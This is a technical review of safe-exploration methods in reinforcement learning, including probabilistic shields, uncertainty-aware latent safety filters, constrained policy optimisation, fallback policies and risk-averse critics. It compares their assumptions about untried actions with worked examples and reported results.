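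*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it. If the true probability is 15%, the robust shield blocks an acceptable action. If it is 25%, the optimistic shield lets the agent reach an unsafe state in one attempt out of four until the data raise the lower end of the interval above 20%.

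With four times as much data and an observed rate of 15%, the interval would shrink to 10–20%, and the robust shield would allow the action. But the agent collects no data on the action while the shield blocks it, which is the self-confirming loop again.

For an untried action, the probability interval for every outcome runs from just above 0 to 1, so the worst case puts nearly all the probability on the most dangerous outcome the known structure permits. If the robot's map shows that a ramp can lead to the upper floor or to a crash, the ramp's worst-case risk is close to 100%. But if the ramp has guard rails, and the map shows that the robot can only reach the top or roll back to the bottom, even the worst outcome is harmless, and the robot may use the ramp without having tested it. A cost critic cannot distinguish these two cases because it has no list of possible outcomes.

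### A robust shield from a fixed dataset

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a robust shield for an agent that learns from existing records and cannot collect more. The designers supply the unsafe states, the target states and a graph of which transitions are possible. The records supply the probabilities. After n trials of an action, the interval for each outcome extends

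√(ln(2/δ_T) / (2n))

on either side of the estimate, where δ_T is the accepted chance of error divided by the number of possible transitions. An action passes if, even in the worst case, the agent can still reach a target without entering an unsafe state with probability above 1 − θ. Here θ is the highest risk the designers accept.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true risk of every action their shield permits is at most θ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like the shield of Jansen and colleagues, theirs ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose θ is 0.2 and an action causes a crash 19% of the time but otherwise returns the agent to where it was. The shield would allow the action each time, and an agent that tried it up to ten times would crash with probability 88%.

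The proof also requires at least one action to pass in every state. When none does, the shield allows the action that looks safest and any others that look almost as safe, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The researchers combined the shield with a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB is designed to improve on the policy that collected the data, but keeps that policy's behaviour for any action with few records. "Safe" here means only that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less reward than the old one, so if the old policy sometimes took a rare and dangerous action, the new one will too. The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability among the permitted ones.

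In tests on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs each, the shield helped most when data were scarce, and the gap between shielded and unshielded agents mostly closed as the datasets grew. In the largest problem, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a grid with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

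The policies that collected the data chose actions at random at least half the time, so the records covered many actions. A robot that had only used the corridor would have no records of the ramp, so a robust shield would keep blocking the ramp unless the map ruled out a crash.

### A shield with a budget for risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of the whole policy instead of each action. The shield starts with a violation budget p, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the safety rule. Before each move, the agent chooses probabilities over its actions and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts these choices only if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities in the model, does not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at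 least the lowest risk the agent can achieve from that state in the worst case.

If the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states and has a risk budget of 5%, it can assign 10% to one state and nothing to the other, provided it can act without risk in the second. Because the budget carries over from step to step, the agent can't keep taking a 19% risk as if it had taken none before.

This shield can also let the agent try an action that a per-action threshold would block. Like S-OPS, it would let the delivery robot take the untried ramp with about 4% probability.

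The paper proves four theorems about the shield:

- **Soundness.** Every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within p under all the probabilities in the robust model, and the agent never runs out of permitted choices.
- **Optimality.** For every policy that is safe throughout the robust model, the shield allows one that earns nearly as much reward.
- **Soundness in the real environment.** If the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every permitted policy is also safe in reality.
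- **Near-optimality in the real environment.** As the learned probabilities approach the true ones, the reward lost because of the shield shrinks toward zero.

In the second theorem, the loss is at most 2Bε, where B is a limit on the size of the total reward and

ε = e / (e + p − r).

Here r is the computed worst-case risk from the starting state and e is the largest numerical error in the computed risks. If p is 0.05, r is 0.01, e is 0.001 and B is 1, the loss is at most about 0.05. If the calculation is exact, the loss is 0. If the shield uses a simplified model of the environment, this theorem also requires that each history in the simplified model match only one real history.

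The fourth theorem gives a numerically much weaker bound, which depends on how long an episode can take to become permanently safe or unsafe. The paper's conservative value for this time grows exponentially with the number of states and is 10^11 steps for ten states and a minimum transition probability of 0.1. The theorem shows that more data eventually removes the loss, but with this value it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much data is needed.

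To learn the intervals, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume they can use a simulator to sample every action in every relevant state. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair, so every action had been tried before the agent started learning. Their method turns such data into a shield, but does not address how an agent could collect the data safely in the real world.

The researchers also need to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Without this, no amount of data could rule out a disaster that has never happened. Suppose there are 100 states and four actions, the overall confidence is 95%, and no possible transition has a probability below 1%. If an action leads to the same state every time, ruling out any other result takes 1,422 samples.

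Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an exact binomial interval. As with visit counts, it needs far less data than the Hoeffding interval that Galesloot and colleagues use. Suppose the robot's two routes can each end in either a delivery or a crash, and the overall confidence is 95%. Bringing the ramp's worst-case risk below 5% then takes 99 crash-free trips with the exact interval, compared with 1,016 with the Hoeffding interval.

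The researchers tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid with bombs. The robust shields met the safety requirement in every case where the researchers could construct one. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy met the requirement, so they could not construct a shield. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward with small and moderate samples, but they frequently failed to meet the safety requirement. As the number of samples increased, the robust shields earned close to the reward of a shield that used the true probabilities.

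The safety measurements are rough because each came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three random seeds. A policy that broke the rule in 10% of episodes would still get through 15 without a violation about one time in five.

### Learning the shield while exploring

Brorholt and colleagues improve the shield while the agent learns, without the simulator samples. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It counts the results of its actions, and after every 1,000 episodes the algorithm updates the intervals and recomputes the shield. In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent can keep the worst-case risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less.

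The first shield is built without data, so nearly every action looks unsafe. The shield then allows the actions whose worst-case risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. For the first 1,000 episodes, it therefore mostly ranks actions by risk and seldom certifies any as safe.

To escape the self-confirming loop, the algorithm ignores the shield 5% of the time and picks a completely random action. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random actions to the ones the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped exploring new actions once the shield had accepted one route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Unrestricted random actions are less safe, though, because a 20-step episode has a 64% chance of including at least one random action without the shield's protection.

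The five environments were:

- an aircraft that must avoid another plane whose altitude changes at random;
- an ant that must get around a predator;
- a grid with several goals and sinkholes;
- a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one;
- a spacecraft-like task with checkpoints near a dangerous gravity well.

The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The shield's first update often reduced the reward for a while, because it suddenly changed which actions the agent was permitted to take.

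Updating the shield more often did not consistently help. Each entry below gives the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode:

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Ant and predator | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
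| Two roads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity well | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

The risk to the aircraft was above 5% in all three settings. The shield does not guarantee a 5% limit for the whole policy, and in this environment it mostly used its fallback rule because learning the other plane's random movements takes a lot of data.

The aircraft results also show that robust shields are not always safer than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and uses it often, so the intervals along it become narrow. The shield then keeps the agent there even if a less familiar route is safer. Suppose the familiar route has a risk of 8% (interval 6–10%) and an unfamiliar one has a risk of 2% (interval 0–60%). A robust shield that has to fall back on the route with the lowest worst-case risk will choose the familiar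 one, which is four times as dangerous. An optimistic shield would let the agent try the unfamiliar route.

The results also depended on how far the shield looked ahead. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, the length of the road, the agent took the safe road. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

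### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

None of these shields works directly for a robot that acts on camera images, because nobody can list all the images that might follow an action. Such a robot can use a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. But the model may predict a harmless result for an action it was not trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car drove toward an obstacle. The training data had no examples of the car entering the obstacle, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere.

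Their method, UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure if it is too uncertain. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, after removing the random variation that they all expect. The safety margin of a predicted state is

min{margin to known failures, κ(ε − u)},

where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

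UNISafe then learns a value for each state, which is the smallest margin the robot would encounter if it acted as safely as possible from there. If the task policy's next action would lead to a value near or below zero, a backup policy takes over. The robot therefore turns away before it reaches the unfamiliar region, much as the water-tank shield acts before the tank is full. Unlike a robust shield, which assumes the worst outcome on a list, UNISafe has no list and treats any unfamiliar outcome as the worst case.

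Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a limit on held-out data. This keeps most of the familiar trajectories mostly below the threshold, which limits false alarms. It does not guarantee how many unfamiliar situations will exceed the threshold.

In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one:

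| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Conservative loss (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Conservative loss with a learned model (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| UNISafe, using all variation between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe, with random variation removed | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The two filters with conservative losses were less effective than one that only avoided known failures. This suggests that raising the estimated danger of unfamiliar actions in general does not replace identifying which predictions are unreliable. The version of UNISafe that did not separate out random variation had slightly fewer failures than the main version but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

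Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, fewer ended in failure with UNISafe than with the filter based only on past failures. The researchers do not claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they warn that the model can be wrong even about situations that count as familiar.

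### Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also uses latent states but keeps a cost critic. It is for agents that adapt to a new task by taking their recent history as an input, without changing the network's weights. Before each action, the shield compares the remaining safety budget with the highest future cost that any of its critics predicts. It multiplies the weight of each candidate action by

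exp(−max{0, predicted cost − remaining budget}).

Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the policy proposes two actions equally often. If their highest predicted costs are 1.5 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.14, so the shield lowers the probability of the second action from 50% to about 12% but doesn't block it. If every candidate exceeded the budget by the same amount, their weights would be equal and the shield would have no effect.

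The paper proves a limit on how much the safety margin, meaning the remaining budget minus the predicted cost, can shrink in one step. The margin for the best candidate at the next step is at least

current margin − critic's error − effect of the latent prediction error.

If the current margin is 0.5 and the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the next margin is at least 0.2. This bound does not guarantee safety for the whole episode, because errors can accumulate and the shield may still select an action with a negative margin.

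The shield was tested on five simulated benchmarks with 100 tasks each. After a few episodes on a new task, the shielded agent earned more reward than the same agent without a shield in four benchmarks, and its average cost was the same or lower in all five. In a dark room with hidden obstacles, the average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.90 while the cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. On the half-cheetah, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the reward also fell, from 253 to 154. The latent predictions were least accurate on this benchmark, which may have made the shield too cautious. At budgets near zero, even small errors led to violations.

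### When the uncertainty signal is wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that networks that predict the next state can agree and still be wrong, as cost critics can. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated car trajectories and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement measure hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The positions and steering commands resembled those in the training data, so the networks agreed on predictions that were no longer correct. The delivery robot would have the same problem in a corridor it had used many times if the floor had just been waxed.

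A signal based on the critic also failed. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety threshold when the critic's estimates are inconsistent with one another. The critic had learned from the same faulty model, so its estimates remained consistent for several steps in the slippery zone, and the car crashed. The Latent Q-Barrier was not tested here, but it has a similar weakness because taking the highest of several cost estimates helps only if at least one is high enough.

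Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. When recent predictions have been wrong, their filter widens the range of possible next states and uses the least safe one. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Uncertainty signals can also make a robot too cautious. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the time scale of the model or delayed its camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the methods tested, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe under these conditions but completed the task more often than any other method.

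In 480 runs on a real robot arm, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the throws were sudden and forceful, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the camera images were delayed, the best of the older methods prevented only half as many failures as the new filter.

The new filter has no formal guarantee of safety, and its main signal, prediction error, arrives only after the robot has acted. It begins each run with its widest range of possible errors, which gives some protection at the start. But if the first trip up the ramp ends in an irreversible crash, the prediction error reveals the danger too late.

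## What other safe-exploration methods assume about untried actions

Pessimistic cost estimates and shields can restrict an action before the agent first takes it. Several other widely used methods have no explicit rule for untried actions and rely instead on how a network generalizes, on a second policy that can take over, or on practice in a setting where failure does little harm. Some of these methods begin to protect only after the agent has caused harm.

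### Penalties that rise after violations

The tuned penalty λ that many CMDP algorithms place on cost is a Lagrange multiplier, and researchers call these algorithms Lagrangian or primal-dual methods. After each update, the algorithm sets

new λ = max{0, λ + α[J_C(π) − d]},

where α is a step size, J_C(π) the policy's expected cost and d the safety budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that only the policy on which training finally settles is sure to satisfy the constraint.

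The formula has no term for uncertainty. If the delivery robot's cost critic starts near zero, the untried ramp looks harmless, and raising λ adds almost no penalty. Suppose the ramp causes a crash 40% of the time, λ starts at 0 and α is 0.01. While the robot uses the ramp, λ rises by 0.01 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.0035 per episode. Even if the critic learned the ramp's true cost immediately, the robot would prefer the ramp until λ reached 1.28, which would take about 366 episodes and almost 150 crashes.

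Starting with a high λ does not solve the problem. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple simulated tasks, the agent satisfied the constraint but sometimes earned much less reward. λ also falls while costs are low, so it may be too low by the time the agent discovers a dangerous new behaviour. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. It roughly satisfied this constraint until it learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then its cost spiked.

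### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues propose constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which applies the budget at each update instead of relying on λ to rise. It uses recent data to estimate how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay within the budget and differ from the current policy by a KL divergence of at most m. If no such policy exists, the next update only reduces cost.

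CPO needs a starting policy that is already within the budget. The expected cost after an update is then at most

d + γε√(2m)/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average difference, in any state, between the cost of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε. To limit the increase in failure probability to 0.05, ε would have to be below about 0.00004, so the bound offers little practical assurance.

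CPO's estimates average over actions the current policy has taken, so they don't include untried actions. CPO limits the risk from these actions by keeping each policy update small. Suppose the robot takes the ramp on 1% of trips and updates its policy every 100 trips. If a batch contains one ramp trip without a crash, the ramp looks better than the corridor. But a KL limit of 0.01 lets the updated policy use the ramp on at most 2.7% of trips. With a 40% crash rate, the next 100 trips would include about one crash on the ramp, while the expected cost, 0.02, would still be within the budget. The robot can therefore discover the danger with little harm, provided that one crash is tolerable.

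In tests with a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin equal to the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This generally improved compliance, but the probability came from a model trained on the agent's own data, so its accuracy for an untried action depends on how well the model generalizes.

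### A second policy that undoes the first

Fallback methods give the agent a second policy that takes over when the first proposes an action that is too risky. SOOPER uses a pessimistic estimate of total cost to decide when to switch. Other fallback methods use different triggers, and the safety of an untried action depends on how accurate the trigger's prediction is for that action.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train the second policy to return the robot to its starting state. Before each action, a critic estimates the value Q_reset(s,a) of handing control to this reset policy afterwards. The reset policy takes over immediately if

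Q_reset(s,a) < Q_min.

If getting back earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the probability of getting back. Moldovan and Abbeel also required a way back. They planned it for small grids, whereas this method learns it with neural networks.

A high value means safety here, so a network that starts near zero, unlike a cost critic that does, is pessimistic about untried actions. Training on reversible actions can also raise its estimates for untried actions, so the initial pessimism may not last. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

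Leave No Trace uses several critics and compares three ways to combine their estimates. The optimistic rule sends the robot back only if every estimate is below Q_min, the realist rule does so if the mean is below Q_min, and the pessimistic rule does so if any estimate is. Suppose Q_min is 0.5 and five critics value a ramp at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. Only the optimistic rule would let the robot continue. In a small grid, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when Q_min was high. In simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

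The method reduces failures. On a task where a robot arm could knock a puck out of reach, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. In the grid, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training.

### Comparing an action with the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start with an existing backup policy. It must be safe from the initial state but may earn little reward. In their algorithm, SAILR, the backup takes over if

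Q_C(s,a) − Q_C(s,backup) > η,

where the first term is the predicted cost of taking action a and then following the backup, and the second is the predicted cost of following the backup immediately.

Suppose η is 0.03 and the backup always takes the corridor, at a cost of 0.01. The ramp passes if the critic estimates its cost at 0.04 or less. But in a state where the backup itself has a 30% chance of failure, an action with a 33% chance of failure also passes. Ten actions that are each 0.03 worse than the backup can also raise an episode's expected cost by 0.3, even if every prediction is correct. SOOPER avoids this accumulation by counting the cost already incurred.

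SAILR treats each takeover as the end of an episode, with a penalty of 1, and any standard learning algorithm can then train the policy. If the rule meets certain conditions, the trained policy's expected cost is at most the backup's plus the learning algorithm's error, even after the designer removes the backup. Apart from the same error, the loss in reward compared with the best policy is at most

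2P/(1 − γ),

where P is the probability that the rule would override the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound says nothing once P passes 50%. If the critic overrates the cost of a safe ramp, the rule overrides the best policy in every episode. Wendl and colleagues criticise SAILR for giving no formal conditions under which takeovers become rare.

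In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes that standard methods had. It can protect the agent starting with its first action, but only if someone supplies a backup policy and a usable cost estimate.

### Learning the backup from recorded failures

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains its own backup policy instead of requiring a ready-made one. It trains a task policy to maximise only reward and a recovery policy to minimise the predicted probability of failure. The recovery policy takes over if that probability exceeds a threshold. The recovery policy and the critic that predicts the probability both train first on records that include failures, which people might collect under supervision. The agent then has some protection from its first action onward, at least against dangers that resemble the recorded ones.

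The critic has no explicit pessimism. If it behaved like the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, its prediction for an unfamiliar action would drift toward the average in its training data. If half the recorded situations led to failure, the prediction would be close to 50% and would trigger the recovery policy. If only 1% did, the prediction would be too low to trigger it, so the critic would allow the ramp. The share of failures in the data would then set the assumption about untried actions, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

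After a takeover, the algorithm trains the task policy as if the policy's proposed action had produced the result. Otherwise, the policy might keep proposing the same blocked action. If the critic wrongly blocks the ramp, the task policy learns to associate the ramp with the results of recovery actions and may start avoiding it without ever trying it.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five others on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. By their measure of task successes relative to violations, it was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method in simulation and three times as efficient on the robot. They note that the agent is safe only if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces risk.

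### Practice where failure is tolerable

A designer can also let an agent fail in a harmless setting first. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a critic in that setting to predict the probability of failure, and uses it to restrict the agent's actions on new tasks. In simulated control problems, this led to substantially fewer failures than earlier methods. The paper leaves open how to handle inputs unlike the critic's training data. For example, a robot that had practised only on dry ramps would face this problem on an icy one.

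In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a complete safety policy in simulation, where they can start the robot in any state. A second policy then learns to reach goals, with the safety policy ready to take over. The method assumes that the physics is much the same everywhere, so a policy that can keep the robot balanced in one place can do so in another.

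The switch depends on how long the safety policy would need to return to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. In the main test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the safety policy took over when this time exceeded 70 steps. The goal policy regained control when its proposed action would keep the time below 30 steps. Predicted outcomes that came too close to failure counted as the maximum time.

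While the goal policy is in control, the takeover test evaluates the safety policy's next action instead of the goal policy's. The goal policy can therefore take an untried action unchecked, and the switch can respond only at the next step. SAILR and SOOPER, by contrast, check the proposed action.

In 12 runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes, far fewer than a learner with no safety mechanism. It reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the unprotected learner, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the edge of the track. In nine runs, a simulated drone using the method made at most seven mistakes per run and reached almost as many goals as the unprotected learner, though with more variation.

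All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had detected the danger too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed sharply beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in that situation. One pre-trained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. The safety policy and its critics did not change during exploration, so the agent could not use its mistakes to improve them. Lowering the takeover threshold from 70 steps to 30 eliminated the cart's mistakes, but the cart could then reach few goals.

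### Risk-averse critics

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is the established risk-averse method that often got stuck on the guarded grid in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It limits the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. In the version that *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses, a critic predicts the mean μ and the variance v of an action's future cost, and the tail cost is

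μ + [φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α]·√v.

φ and Φ are the density and distribution functions of the standard normal distribution. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the factor in brackets is 1.755.

WCSAC's formula resembles the mean plus k standard deviations that Wu and colleagues use. Their standard deviation measures disagreement between critics, while WCSAC's measures how much the cost varies by chance, as predicted by a critic that may never have been trained on the action.

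Suppose the robot must keep its tail cost below 0.2, and the corridor has a known crash rate of 1%. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the formula gives a tail cost of 0.18, which is within the limit. If the network gives the untried ramp the same estimate as the corridor, the ramp passes too. But if the ramp causes a crash 40% of the time, the worst 10% of its outcomes are all crashes, and its true tail cost is 1. More trips through the corridor would not correct this error.

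Greater risk aversion may not help either. With a 1% crash rate, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 corridor trips are all crash-free. The critic could then predict a mean and a variance of 0 for both routes, and the tail cost would be 0 for any α.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows that the true tail cost differs from the predicted one by at most e/√α, where e is the root-mean-square error of the predicted cost distribution. If e is 0.05 and α is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.16. But calculating e requires the true distribution, which the agent doesn't have, especially for an untried action.

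Risk-averse critics are useful once an agent has enough data. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, WCSAC met its tail limit on every training seed in two of four simulated walking and running tasks. These results are for trained policies and exclude harm done during training.

### Pessimism in the policy update

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) builds pessimism into policy updates. The algorithm first finds a slightly different policy that recent data suggest would perform worse. It then calculates the change that would most improve this worse policy and applies that change to the actual policy.

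The paper analyses the effect for a policy that draws actions from a standard normal distribution. If an action lies a distance x from the mean, an ordinary update moves the policy in proportion to x. SHAPO replaces x with

y·exp[(x² − y²)/2],

where y is x − ρ if the action did worse than average, x + ρ if it did better, and ρ sets the degree of pessimism. With x = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the policy moves 30% further after a bad result and 24% less after a good one. With the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, ρ is only about 0.014, and both changes are below 4%. "Worse than average" can also mean low reward, so SHAPO discourages rare actions that disappoint for any reason.

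An action the agent has never taken contributes nothing to the update, so SHAPO can make the robot react more strongly to its first crash on the ramp but does not keep it off the ramp beforehand. SHAPO is also least pessimistic at the start, which leaves the agent least protected when most actions are untried. Under the paper's statistical interpretation, the worse policy at that same setting represents the 44th percentile of plausible performance after 100 independent records and the 16th after 5,000. Mani and colleagues consider the weaker early pessimism desirable because early caution could suppress exploration.

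SHAPO was added to CPO, two other constrained learners and a method that tracks the remaining budget. In four simulated navigation and walking tasks, with five seeds each, it improved safety, reward or both. It also made very high-cost episodes less frequent. The gain in safety came from the policy update, since applying a similar technique only to the critic did not make exploration safer. Too large a setting for SHAPO made training unstable.

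### How the methods compare and combine

| Family | Assumption about an untried action | Prior knowledge | Guarantee | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | None beyond the network's default | None | Final policy meets the budget if training converges | Harm occurs before the penalty rises |
| CPO | None, but its use can grow only slowly | A starting policy within budget | A limit on excess cost per update, usually too loose to help | Recent data miss a rare danger |
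| Fallback policies | As safe as the trigger predicts | A backup policy, recorded failures or a chance to reset | SAILR's final cost stays near the backup's; the others depend on a correct critic | The trigger misses the danger or acts too late |
| Safety learned in advance | Similar to something in practice | A setting where failure is tolerable | Depends on how well practice matches the task | The agent meets a situation it did not practise |
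| Risk-averse critics | None beyond the network's default | None | None during learning | A small predicted spread hides ignorance |
| SHAPO | None until the first trial | Whatever the underlying method needs | None of its own | The first trial is the disaster |
| Pessimistic critics | Costly until data show otherwise | Safe initial data or a baseline policy | Budget holds if the estimates are true upper bounds | Safe actions stay blocked, or critics agree on a low estimate |
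| Shields | Any outcome the designers' model allows | A list of possible outcomes | Safety rule holds if the model is right | The model omits an outcome or allows too many |

Risk-averse and pessimistic critics combine well because risk-averse critics account for randomness in outcomes, while pessimistic critics account for lack of data. An agent can train several risk-averse critics and add a multiple of their disagreement to their average estimate of the tail cost. If their estimates for the ramp average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.04, adding two standard deviations gives 0.23, which is above the limit of 0.2. This method would still fail if all the critics made the same mistake.

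Fallback policies work well with safety learned in advance, as in *Recovery RL*. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest that disagreement between critics could also trigger the switch to the fallback, and that the safety policy could keep learning during exploration. SHAPO and CPO could improve the task policy while a fallback checks each action. But CPO's estimates assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, so the algorithm has to account for takeovers, for example by ending the episode when the fallback takes over, as SAILR does.

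Combined safety margins can block even familiar actions. Suppose a pessimistic critic adds 0.03 to the corridor's cost of 0.01, and the designer lowers the filter's threshold from 0.05 to 0.03. The robot could use the corridor with either precaution alone, but with both, the corridor's estimated cost of 0.04 exceeds the threshold. A pessimistic trigger also needs a way to gather evidence about the actions it blocks, such as the 4% of episodes in which the safety budget allows the robot to try the ramp.
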